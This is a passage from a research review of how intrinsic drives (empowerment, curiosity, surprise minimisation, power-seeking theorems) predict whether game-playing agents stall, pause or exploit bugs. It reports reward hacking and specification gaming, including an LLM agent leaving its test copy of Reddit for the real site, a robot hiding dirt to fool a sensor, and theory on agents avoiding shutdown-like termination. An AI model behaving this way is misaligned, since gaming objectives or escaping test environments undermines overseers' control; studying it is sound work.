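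Other work has used empowerment as a reward for learning. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, studied it in settings where ordinary rewards are rare. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds an estimate similar to Mohamed and Rezende's as an extra reward for practical versions of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its surroundings. This is meant to make the agent explore by drawing it to states where it has more control.

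Salge and colleagues describe a somewhat different use, in which empowerment identifies good states once the agent knows how its surroundings work. An agent with plenty of options has no need to find out what lies beyond its horizon.

The 2005 definition also assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the empowerment of a person acting alongside a robot, and lets the person react to each new observation. Empowerment is never lower under this version than under the original, because the person can still ignore the observations. The difference could matter for pausing. A player who watches an unpredictable piece fall can wait until the last safe moment to pause, while a player with a fixed sequence has to guess when that moment will come.

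### Language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used a related quantity to evaluate language models, not to give them a drive for empowerment. They recorded what the models did in text games and on websites, then estimated how much information each action carried about later states.

Song and colleagues' "effective empowerment" uses the agent's actual choices instead of searching for the best possible ones. An agent that stays paused forever has 1 bit of empowerment by the 2005 definition, because it could resume, but 0 bits by their measure, because its action never varies.

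The method, called EELMA, turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. It then scores how well the current observation predicts a later one, and how well the observation and the action together predict it. The difference between the two scores estimates the action's influence. In two text games, the estimates closely tracked values that Song and colleagues calculated directly.

Models with more effective empowerment generally did better. Without the instruction to reason before acting, a model's empowerment in a grid game fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and its performance fell too. On websites, empowerment correlated strongly with reward in three of four areas, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, but the correlation across all the website results combined was only 0.39.

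In one failure that resembles an exploit, the model Qwen2.5 did badly on tasks in a copy of the discussion site Reddit but had fairly high empowerment. In 40% of its attempts, it left the test copy and went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. That gave it many more pages to reach, none of which helped with the task.

This example shows that the empowerment measure can give a high value to leaving the test environment. It does not show the drive producing an exploit, because Qwen was not acting to increase its empowerment. A model trained to raise that value would have an incentive to look for such exits, much as the theory predicts for bugs that open new areas.

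In another test, a model had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration site. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative value comes from the approximation. Song and colleagues suggest using the measure to spot when an agent gains access to more resources, but warn that optimising for it could encourage agents to game the metric or explore unsafely.

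A high empowerment score did not always mean real control. In a set of customer-service tasks that the models nearly always failed, smaller models had higher empowerment scores because they invented many different tool calls and received many different error messages. A game-playing agent trained on such an estimate could likewise treat different error screens as different options.

### Cost, horizon and sensors

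The most practical objection is the amount of computation required. A Nintendo controller allows 256 button combinations, so five frames, a twelfth of a second, allow about 1.1 trillion sequences. In a deterministic game, Anthony and colleagues avoid most of this work by keeping only one sequence for each state reached. The computation then grows with the number of states, which is usually far smaller than the number of sequences. However, the computation for their second horizon still grows exponentially.

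*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, by Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, proposes another shortcut, based on a search method common in game-playing programs. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) compresses images before estimating empowerment, but notes that the problem is hard even when the agent knows the rules and can see everything. Methods that need less computation make the drive usable in more games, but they rely on estimates, which an agent may be able to exploit.

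The choice of horizon is a deeper problem because it changes what the agent prefers. If the horizon is too short, the agent misses dangers and opportunities that lie just beyond it. The one-step Tetris player rates a low stack and a high one equally until the stack nearly reaches the top. If the horizon is too long, every place can look the same. Salge and colleagues describe a 100-square maze where an agent with 100 steps can reach every square from any other. Its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands, so it has no reason to move.

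Anthony and colleagues' second horizon partly responds to this by letting the player judge its later prospects roughly instead of stopping at a fixed point. But someone still has to choose the length of both horizons, and in the Sokoban level, changing the second from three moves to five made the player wait beside the box instead of clearing the door.

Empowerment depends just as much on the choice of sensors. In Klyubin and colleagues' grid, a movable box raised an agent's five-step empowerment from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 if the agent could sense the box, and otherwise made no difference. More sensing is not always better, because an agent that sensed every action it had ever taken could tell all its action sequences apart, so every state would have the same, maximum empowerment.

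A console's memory could cause this problem. Suppose the player senses all of it, and one byte records the buttons pressed most recently. Each of the 256 combinations then stores a different value in that byte, even on the game-over screen. The player would still have 8 bits of one-step empowerment after losing, so it would have no reason to pause. Sensing only the picture on the screen would restore its aversion to losing, provided the buttons had no visible effect on the game-over screen.

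Salge and colleagues see this as an opportunity because a designer can steer an agent by choosing what it senses. For instance, an agent that senses only its location will favor positions from which it can reach many places. This works, but it brings back some of the task-specific design that empowerment was supposed to avoid. A prediction about pausing is also incomplete without the agent's sensors and horizon.

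An agent that only keeps its options open may never do what its designer wants. Salge and colleagues accept that it will not seek a goal that has low empowerment. Anthony and colleagues reply that a game's rules often contain part of the goal already, as in Pac-Man, where a player has to survive to do anything else. This argument is much weaker for games in which winning ends play.

Other researchers have combined empowerment with goals. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton designed a companion character that uses a version of empowerment to help a human player reach their goals. *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, by Catenacci Volpi and Polani, combines the measure with a task of the agent's own. Adding a goal could stop an agent from pausing just before a win, but not necessarily from pausing a lost game of Tetris. Once no move can achieve the goal, the agent's choices may differ only in the options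 they leave open.

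## What curiosity, surprise minimisation and power-seeking theory predict

Drives other than empowerment could also make a player avoid game over without a score. Researchers have built agents that seek surprises, agents that avoid them, and simulated objects that move towards the widest range of possible futures. Power-seeking theory assumes no special drive and describes which choices suit most goals. Each of these can explain why a player stays alive, but they make different predictions about whether it will pause the game.

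### Curiosity and the predictable pause screen

A curious agent earns reward when its predictions fail. A neural network predicts what will follow from the current screen and the agent's action, and the reward is

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

Here x is the current screen, a is the action and x′ is the next screen. The function φ reduces a screen to a shorter list of numbers, and p is the probability the network gave to the result. The reward is near zero for a result the network gave a probability close to 100%, and 4.6 for one it gave 1%. The network keeps training on the screens the agent encounters, so the reward for any repeatable event fades.

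A pause screen is very predictable, so a curious player should soon leave it, even when it is about to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lost game restarts, the first 100 steps are too familiar to earn any reward, and each later step earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ / 0.01, or about 37, while pausing forever is worth 0 and playing on without losing is worth 100. The player therefore has a reason to avoid losing by playing well, but not by pausing. If game over were permanent, losing and pausing would both soon earn nothing, and curiosity would give no lasting reason to choose either.

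Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor any signal that an episode had ended. The researchers removed the ending signal because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce high scores.

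The agents avoided dying anyway. Burda and colleagues attribute this to death returning them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, while running out of lives restores the familiar wall. This explanation follows from the reward formula. A direct test would be to send the agent somewhere unfamiliar after each death and see whether it still avoided dying.

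Curious agents collected more points than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the network summarised the screen. In Super Mario Bros., an agent in a larger training run discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well because game designers tend to reward progress with something new. A curious agent can do worse than random play when points have little to do with novelty, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

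These results are good evidence that an agent can learn to stay alive without any reward for survival. They do not test the prediction about pausing, because an Atari joystick has no pause button.

### The Pong rallies

Burda and colleagues also had curious agents control both paddles in two-player Pong. The same network played both sides, so the score was uninformative, and they measured episode length instead. The rallies grew longer during training, eventually becoming so long that, in the researchers' words, they "break our Atari emulator".

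After a certain number of steps, the emulator began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agents' actions. The researchers described the agents' policy, rather than the emulator, as crashing because of the radical change in colours. Nothing in their account suggests that the agents had learned to cause the fault. The agents kept the ball in play, and the emulator malfunctioned once the game had gone on long enough.

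The rallies show that curiosity can lead agents to prolong a game without pausing it. An endless rally looks the same as a stall on the scoreboard, but the moving ball and paddles keep giving the agents something to predict. A pause screen would soon give them no curiosity reward.

### The noisy television

Some events never become predictable. If a television switches to one of 16 channels at random, even a perfect prediction network can give the right channel only a 1 in 16 chance. Each press of the remote control then gives the agent a surprise reward of log₂ 16, or 4 bits, however often the agent presses it. With perfect prediction, the average reward for a random event equals the event's entropy, and more training cannot reduce it further.

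Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment into a maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from a goal worth 1 point. Agents that received only the reward for reaching the goal never found it, while those that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

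A curious player could therefore stall if part of the game produced endless random changes. It might stay on a pause screen with a random animation, or on a crashed game that kept filling the screen with random colours, because the changes could keep earning it reward. It would not stay on a still pause screen, and a crash that froze the picture would soon earn it nothing. Burda and colleagues did not see agents get stuck on noise in their game experiments, so they built the maze.

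Curiosity should draw an agent to bugs that open new areas until those areas become familiar, but not to a bug that only gives points repeatedly. For example, the key bug that Mhammedi and Cohan found in Montezuma's Revenge could have trapped their search because it kept raising the score, not because it remained new.

### Surprise minimisation in Tetris

Surprise minimisation is close to the opposite of curiosity. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave agents more reward for reaching states like those they had already seen in the same episode:

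r(s) = log p(s)

The probability p(s) comes from a model of the episode so far, which the program updates after every step. The Tetris experiment used a board four squares wide and ten high, with pieces made of three squares. For each square on the board, the model recorded θ, the fraction of earlier frames in which that square was filled. A filled square adds log θ to the reward, and an empty one adds log(1 − θ).

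For example, a square that was filled in 10% of earlier frames subtracts about 0.1 from the reward when it is empty and 2.3 when filled. Clearing rows usually keeps most of the board empty, which makes the board's appearance easy to predict.

With this reward alone, the agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped dying. It matched an agent that received a penalty of 1 for each death. Two novelty-seeking agents did worse over time because they built increasingly varied piles of blocks instead of clearing them.

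#### What a pause button would change

Berseth and colleagues describe no pause action in their version of Tetris, but the formula implies that pausing would raise the reward. If a filled square had been filled in 30 of the first 100 frames, it would subtract 1.2 from the reward. After 900 paused frames, it would have been filled in 930 out of 1,000 and would subtract only 0.07. The same would happen with the other squares, so the reward would climb towards 0, the highest possible value.

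A surprise-minimising player should pause whether it is winning or losing, because a paused game is more predictable than even very good play. It might pause early in a game, while the board is still low.

Berseth and colleagues expect their method to produce useful skills only in "unstable" environments, which keep changing in unpredictable ways unless the agent controls them. Ordinary Tetris is unstable because new pieces keep arriving. A pause button would let the agent make the game stable without learning to play.

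Another of their experiments, a game called HauntedHouse, resembles this choice. Enemies chased the agent, and a safe room lay beyond doors that moved between episodes. Trained agents accepted more surprise while searching for the doors in return for much less once inside, but they learned to do this only with an extra reward for exploration. A player might also need to explore to discover that the pause button leads to a quiet screen.

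#### Losing on purpose

The Tetris result also depended on removing the real game over. In an appendix, Berseth and colleagues report that agents tended to end games early. In Tetris, the agents quickly stacked pieces in a single tower, which produced little variety before the game ended. In Doom, they ended each episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting state.

The researchers made the Doom player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they cleared the board after a loss but continued the episode and kept its record of past frames. The agent could no longer escape by losing, so it had to learn to clear rows.

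The reward formula may also explain the early endings. In Tetris, the reward is never above 0, which creates the same bias towards ending episodes early as negative rewards do in imitation learning. Surprise minimisation can keep a player alive, but only when the experiment makes losing less attractive than continuing, because a static game-over screen would be as predictable as a pause.

### The dark-room objection

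Philosophers and neuroscientists had argued about a similar problem before these experiments. According to neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory of the brain, living things act to minimise surprise. Critics objected that the best way to do this would be to stay in a dark, unchanging room. Animals generally don't do this, and they would starve if they did.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, responded with an imagined conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. The reply rests on what "surprise" means. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* expresses the difference in symbols:

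- H[S] is the long-run surprise of the states an agent encounters, considered on their own.
- H[S | m] is the long-run surprise of those states relative to the agent's own model, m.

Evolution and experience have given animals models that include food, water and company, so most animals would find a long stay in a dark room surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might be an exception.

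The dispute continued after this reply. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in a review of the book *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, argues that staying in a dark room would still be the best way to reduce surprise, so there must be more to perception and action than reducing surprise. *Controlled optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) answers a further version of the objection, raised by Sun and Firestone.

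The reply is reasonable as an account of animals, but it makes the theory's predictions depend on what the model contains. The objection holds for Berseth and colleagues' agent, which began each episode with no expectations from earlier ones and so had nothing in its model that would have made a long pause surprising.

The same study shows that changing an agent's model can change its behaviour. The researchers started some Tetris agents with a chosen picture of the board in memory, such as a checkerboard, and the agents arranged their pieces to resemble it. An agent that started with many pictures of ordinary play might likewise avoid a pause screen that looked different. But its designers would then have put much of the task into the model, so general surprise minimisation alone would not explain the behaviour.

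### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, took an idea from physics and proposed that intelligent behaviour could come from a force that pushes a system towards states with many possible futures:

F = T ∇S

S is the entropy of all the paths the system could follow up to a time horizon τ. The symbol ∇S gives the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. The paper uses an integral over continuous paths. For separate paths, the entropy is

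S = −k Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each path and k is a physical constant. If N paths are equally likely, S = k ln N.

The entropy of future paths resembles empowerment in a deterministic game, but it depends on whole paths, not only the results an agent can reach, and it includes variety that comes from chance. Random new pieces in Tetris increase this entropy, so a player in a safe position has an extra reason not to pause. A noisy television also increases it, but doesn't increase empowerment if the agent cannot choose the channel.

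#### Counting the futures of a losing player

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes a version of the principle for separate choices. This version treats all available future paths as equally likely, so an agent is more likely to make a choice that leads to more of them.

Suppose a Tetris player's next move must either lose the game or pause it. From the pause screen, it can stay paused or resume, and game over is permanent. If it looks five steps ahead, it has 13 possible paths. One begins with game over and 12 begin with a pause, so it pauses with probability 12/13, or about 92%.

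Once the player has paused, it has 20 five-step paths. Twelve begin by staying paused and eight by resuming, so it stays paused 60% of the time. Otherwise it returns to the brink, where it again has a 1 in 13 chance of losing. On average, it loses after 43 steps. If it always chose the option with more paths, it would stay paused forever.

Like empowerment, counting paths discourages an agent from making a winning move that ends the game or causing a crash that freezes it, but encourages it to exploit a fault that opens new areas.

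#### Demonstrations and criticism

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four physical systems. In the simplest, the force pushed a particle towards the middle of a box. In another, it made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The other two simulations copied tests of animal intelligence:

- A disc too large to enter a tube struck a smaller disc, which went in and knocked out an object.
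- Two discs in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string together, which brought an object within reach.

None of these was a video game. In a TEDx talk, *A new equation for intelligence*, Wissner-Gross (2013) presented Entropica, software that applied the principle more widely. The talk, as subtitled in Amara's *Intelligence -- what is it?*, includes a demonstration of Entropica playing Pong against itself. The demonstration is brief and does not test what a losing player would do.

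Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute told Inside Science that the original paper was provocative and "not science as usual". Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, made a more specific mathematical objection. If a system moves in separate time steps and the random noise is the same in every state, the paths have the same entropy wherever the system starts, so the force is zero. In continuous time, the entropy depends on a reference function that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify, so their description is incomplete.

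Kappen's objection weakens the claim that this is a general law of physics. It matters less for a game, where the effect of random input depends on the state. Random button presses lead to many different futures from a healthy position in Tetris, but to only one after a permanent game over. According to the original paper, the force disappears if both the system and its surroundings are deterministic. A player in a deterministic emulator would therefore have to treat its own future button presses as random, as in the path-counting example.

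### Power-seeking without a special drive

An agent might keep its options open simply because doing so helps with most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They worked out what the best policies for most reward functions have in common, where a reward function gives a reward to each state of the game.

They defined the power an agent has in a state s as

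POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the best return the agent can get from that state, and R(s) is the reward for already being there. The average is over a range of reward functions, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanent game-over screen has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of one state. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it can choose the state with the higher reward, so its current state has a POWER of 2/3.

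#### The symmetry condition

The power-seeking theorems apply when the options after one action include a copy of the options after another. This means that swapping certain states in pairs turns every option after the second action into an option after the first. One version also requires that no other action leads to either set of options.

Swapping the rewards of those states then turns every reward function that favours the action with fewer options into one that favours the action with more. When Turner and colleagues count all the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states, they therefore find that at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other.

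*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a Pac-Man example in which a ghost to the player's left is about to catch it. Going left leads to a single game-over state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible end states or cycles. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future should avoid the ghost, even though most of those functions look nothing like Pac-Man's score.

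An agent can avoid game over without a drive for power. Turner and colleagues also show that an action leading to a state with more POWER can be optimal less often. In one small example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal a third of the time, while the alternative leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal two-thirds of the time.

#### What the theorems imply about pausing

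One result is that agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any particular state where they can remain forever, such as a pause screen, if other such states are available. They may still enter a pause screen and leave again. A game-over screen is also such a state, but it has no way out, so these agents tend to avoid entering it.

The tendency can be weak when few options remain. Take the losing player that can only lose or pause, and give the brink, the pause screen and the game-over screen independent random rewards between 0 and 1. The best long-run choices are:

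| Best policy | Share of reward functions |
|---|---|
| Lose and stay on the game-over screen | 42% |
| Stay paused for ever | 33% |
| Keep pausing and resuming | 25% |

Pausing at least once is best for 58% of these reward functions, but pausing permanently is best for only a third. Earlier in the game, there are many more alternatives to any particular pause screen. However, each Tetris board has its own pause screen, so an agent might still pause for ever at whichever board gives it the most reward.

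With random rewards, a permanent victory screen is no more attractive than game over. Power-seeking theory therefore predicts that most such agents would avoid an immediate win if playing on or pausing gave them more places to end up. Designers usually reward winning, which can reverse the prediction.

### Agents that are neither optimal nor random

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their results are limited because trained agents are rarely optimal and designers do not choose rewards at random. They also noted that the results cover only finite environments that the agent can observe completely.

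*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the argument to agents that are not optimal. It replaced optimality with retargetability, meaning that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings might be rewards or other numbers that affect the agent's decisions.

A simplified Pac-Man has three outcomes: dying, reaching a cherry or reaching an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Dying has the highest value in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four. More generally, if each setting that leads to death corresponds to n different settings that lead to survival, with no overlap, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

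The decision rule does not have to be sensible. One example rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Another always chooses death, so changing its settings cannot redirect it and the theorem does not apply.

Turner and Tadepalli used Montezuma's Revenge to argue that better learning algorithms are easier to redirect. In their example, an agent earns reward for the items it holds at the end of an episode. DQN, the earlier Atari learner, cannot get out of the first room, so changing the value of items elsewhere doesn't change what it does. A better explorer could collect a key in the first room or go further to find a sword. If it stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two items' values makes it leave for the sword.

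#### Redirecting buttons or outcomes

If an agent's settings only change which button it prefers, most settings will not select the one button that avoids death. But if the agent can plan, and the settings change which outcome it prefers, most of them can lead to that button, because pressing it keeps many outcomes available.

The same reasoning applies to pausing a lost game. An agent with an arbitrary favourite button will probably not press Start, because Start is only one of many inputs. An agent that chooses buttons for their later results has more reason to press Start, if it has learned that Start pauses the game.

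Turner and colleagues describe an agent with a huge number of actions, only two of which lead to certain valuable options. In theory, those options increase the agent's power, but they are of little use to it because it will almost certainly never find them. The same applies to a glitch that needs an exact series of inputs.

This extension addresses the objection that trained agents are not optimal, but not the objection that designers don't choose rewards at random. Counting how many reward functions favour survival does not show how likely a designer is to choose one of them. Turner and Tadepalli also accept that training on a reward does not necessarily produce an agent that pursues it. When the objective is known, its details are a better guide to behaviour than the theory. OpenAI's racing boat avoided finishing its course, as the theory would suggest, but the points it could collect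 in the lagoon explain this directly.

### Predictions for four behaviours

The table assumes that a win or loss ends play permanently, the pause screen stays still, a crash freezes the picture, and the agent can predict what each action does. The first row applies the earlier stalling calculation to an agent with ordinary rewards for winning and losing, and the second covers empowerment.

| Theory | Pausing when losing | Pausing when about to win | Using a bug that opens new states | Crashing the game |
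|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for wins and losses | Yes, if the chance of winning is low enough | No | Only if it improves the result | Only if a crash counts as better than the likely result |
| Empowerment | Yes | Yes, or another move that avoids the win | Yes, within its horizon | No, though no worse than losing |
| Curiosity | Only while the pause screen is new | No, but it may prolong play | Yes, until the states become familiar | Only while the result is new |
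| Surprise minimisation | Yes, though a still game-over screen is as good | Yes, though a still victory screen is as good | No, unless it leads somewhere more predictable | Yes |
| Causal entropic forces | Yes | Yes, or another move that avoids the win | Yes | No, though no worse than losing |
| Power-seeking theory, for most rewards | A weak tendency, not necessarily for ever | A tendency to avoid the win, by pausing or playing on | A tendency to, if it adds places to end up | A tendency not to, though no worse than losing |

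## Preventing stalls and exploits, and using agents to find bugs

Removing the pause button prevents any kind of agent from pausing to avoid losing. The agent still has a reason to stall, however, so it may find another way. In Atari Tennis, for example, players stall by not serving, and designers cannot prevent that by removing a button.

Many buttons and moves also have legitimate uses. Murphy's program needed Start to get past the title screen, and its long pause in Bubble Bobble gave it time to find an escape. A Go program that could never pass would have to fill in its own territory once it ran out of useful moves, and could lose stones that had been safe.

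Many Atari researchers have given agents only the joystick actions that do something in each game. Toromanoff and colleagues prefer to offer all 18, because choosing the useful ones builds in knowledge of the game. For some games, the list of useful actions differs between versions of the standard Atari software, which made a published Breakout result hard to reproduce. But an agent with more actions to try probably takes longer to learn that Fire starts the game.

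A compromise is to keep the pause button but limit its use. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes a test on unfamiliar games in which an agent may restart the level, but each restart counts as one action. The agent gets 3L + 10 actions, where L is the length of a planning program's solution, so a level with a 20-action solution allows 70. If pausing counted towards such a limit, an agent could pause briefly but not forever.

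### Ending a game that makes no progress

A time limit eventually stops every stall, and a no-progress rule can stop one sooner. The designer has to choose what counts as progress. Under Toromanoff and colleagues' Atari rules, a game ends after five minutes without reward. *VideoGameBench* (2025), a test of AI models on popular video games, ended a run if the screen stayed exactly the same for more than 100 steps. It also ended a run if the agent spent $30, or about 2,000 steps, without reaching a new checkpoint. The checkpoint rule was mainly meant to stop long loops, such as an agent in Doom II revisiting the same places.

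Checking for an unchanged screen detects an ordinary pause, but it misses a character walking back and forth or a pause screen with blinking text. The reward rule detects both, but not an agent that keeps scoring in a loop. In the Atari game Bank Heist, for example, Toromanoff and colleagues' agent kept collecting a bonus that reappeared at each change of level, until time ran out. A checkpoint rule would stop that too, but someone has to choose the checkpoints for every game.

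A strict rule can also interrupt good play. Playfun's useful pause in Bubble Bobble lasted about 100 decisions, so a limit of 50 unchanged decisions would have ended the game before Bub escaped.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* argues for a fixed 30-minute time limit because agents in games such as Kangaroo can go round in circles forever. Toromanoff and colleagues oppose a fixed limit because it hides differences between strong agents. Researchers can avoid this choice by reporting scores at several time limits.

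These rules do not show why an agent stopped making progress. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), models had to find their way through mazes. An episode ended after 30 steps with no change in the agent's position, its inventory or the maze's mechanisms. This rule ended 139 of the 150 episodes. The mazes had no losing state to avoid, so the agents were apparently just stuck.

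### Counting an unfinished game as a loss

Ending a stalled game does not remove the gain from stalling if the game still scores zero and a loss scores less. Similarly, in chess, either player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which benefits a player who was losing.

Counting an unfinished game as a loss closes the gap. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss costs 1, and an agent has a 20% chance of winning. Ignoring discounting, playing on is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. If a stalled game scores 0, the agent should stall. If a stalled game counts as a loss, stalling is worth −1 and the agent should play on. In general, playing on is worth

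pw − (1 − p)l = −l + p(w + l)

This is better than −l whenever the agent has any chance of winning, however large the penalty for losing.

With discounting, the loss also has to come soon enough. The table uses the same agent with 100 steps of the game left and γ = 0.99.

| How a stalled game counts | Stall | Play on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0 | 0 | −0.22 | Stall |
| A loss after 30 steps | −0.74 | −0.22 | Play on |
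| A loss after 500 steps | −0.007 | −0.22 | Stall |

For this agent, the rule works only if the loss comes within about 150 steps. An agent that can't win would still gain by stalling if the rule took effect after the game would otherwise have ended.

The training software also has to treat the cut-off as a real ending. If it records the cut-off as an interruption and gives no penalty, a paused game with an estimated value of 0 keeps that value, and the agent learns nothing from the rule.

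Some tests of AI agents avoid the problem by counting only completed games. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) gives agents an hour for each set of puzzles and requires the testing software to confirm a win on every level, rather than accepting an agent's announcement that it has finished. Stalling and crashing then score the same as losing, so a losing agent gains nothing by doing either.

The cost is that agents also lose through faults they did not cause, such as the emulator bug that makes BattleZone get stuck.

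Ending each training episode at the first lost life would help with the Road Runner exploit, in which an agent died to replay part of Level 1, because points from the replay would no longer count. Several well-known Atari learners, including DQN and the original Rainbow, were trained this way. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* accepts that this method teaches agents to avoid losing lives, but rejects it because it relies on knowledge specific to certain games. The method would also prevent an agent from learning when losing a life is worthwhile.

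### Shaping rewards so that loops earn nothing extra

Designers often add rewards for progress because an agent may take too long to reach the real goal by chance. The agent can then collect these rewards in a loop without reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

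Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the standard solution, gives a simplified version. The bicycle has four positions in a row, followed by a goal worth 100. Each move between positions costs 1, and a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Riding forward and back again therefore earns

(−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1

Without discounting, the rider can repeat this for ever and collect more than the goal is worth.

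The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 3, but a move back now loses 3. These cancel over a round trip, so the total is −2, the same as for two moves without shaping.

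The same thing happens in any loop. For a loop through states A, B and C without discounting, the extra rewards are

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero.

With discounting, most of the terms still cancel. Over T steps from s₀ to s_T, the extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that individual steps in a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. But if play never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, so every policy that starts in the same state receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), whether or not it loops.

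If the game can end, designers usually set the potential of every ending to zero. Otherwise, an agent could gain by stalling in a high-potential state until time ran out. With γ = 0.99 and a time limit 100 steps away, stalling in a state with a potential of 10 would add about 3.7 to the agent's discounted return.

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. They also showed that other added rewards can change the best policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. For example, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a fixed bonus for every step can favour delaying the end of the game. A one-off bonus for reaching a milestone does not build up this way, but it can still change which route is best.

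The guarantee does not cover how fast an agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a badly chosen potential can lead an agent to explore the wrong parts of a game, which can slow its learning without limit.

#### Why shaping cannot repair a bad objective

Because shaping preserves the best policies, it also preserves bad behaviour that the original objective favours. For example, if pausing forever is the best policy before shaping, it remains so afterwards.

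Potential-based shaping would have helped with the circling boat in CoastRunners if the points for targets were only guidance towards finishing the race, as Krakovna and colleagues describe them. If the points were the objective itself, as in OpenAI's account, circling would have remained the best policy until the researchers changed the objective.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot that could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Its reward came from a sensor that treated covered dirt as clean, and potential-based shaping guided it towards dirt and, when it was carrying some, towards the bin. After 500 episodes of training, the robot covered two pieces of dirt and put none in the bin.

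Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt and for still holding dirt when time ran out. After 800 episodes of training, the new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

The paper describes the gaming as eliminated, but by its own accounts the robot ended the episode holding a third piece, which the sensor already counted as clean. Half of each training batch also came from demonstrations of proper cleaning, so the penalty was not the only change. In an earlier version, the software accidentally overwrote these demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the first robot. The demonstrations may have mattered as much as the penalty. Osei tested only one room layout, and the penalties required knowing both tricks in advance.

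### Fixing the fault and training again

Fixing a bug stops the exploit that depends on it, but the agent may find another, because a patch corrects only one false assumption about the game.

Some of the best evidence comes from programs that exploit a weakness in an opponent's play. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes programs trained to beat the Go program KataGo. The first ones tricked KataGo into passing when it should have played on, but this worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers then trained new programs against a version of KataGo protected from this trick, and these learned a different strategy that worked even when KataGo searched deeply.

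Similarly, an agent in Road Runner found a new way to die after an automatic blocker stopped the usual one. But a repair worked in Rise of Atlantis, where the grain-farming strategy disappeared when the researchers changed the minimum price. None of these cases shows how often an agent finds a second fault in a game engine after a patch. To measure that, researchers would have to fix each bug, retrain several agents and count the new exploits.

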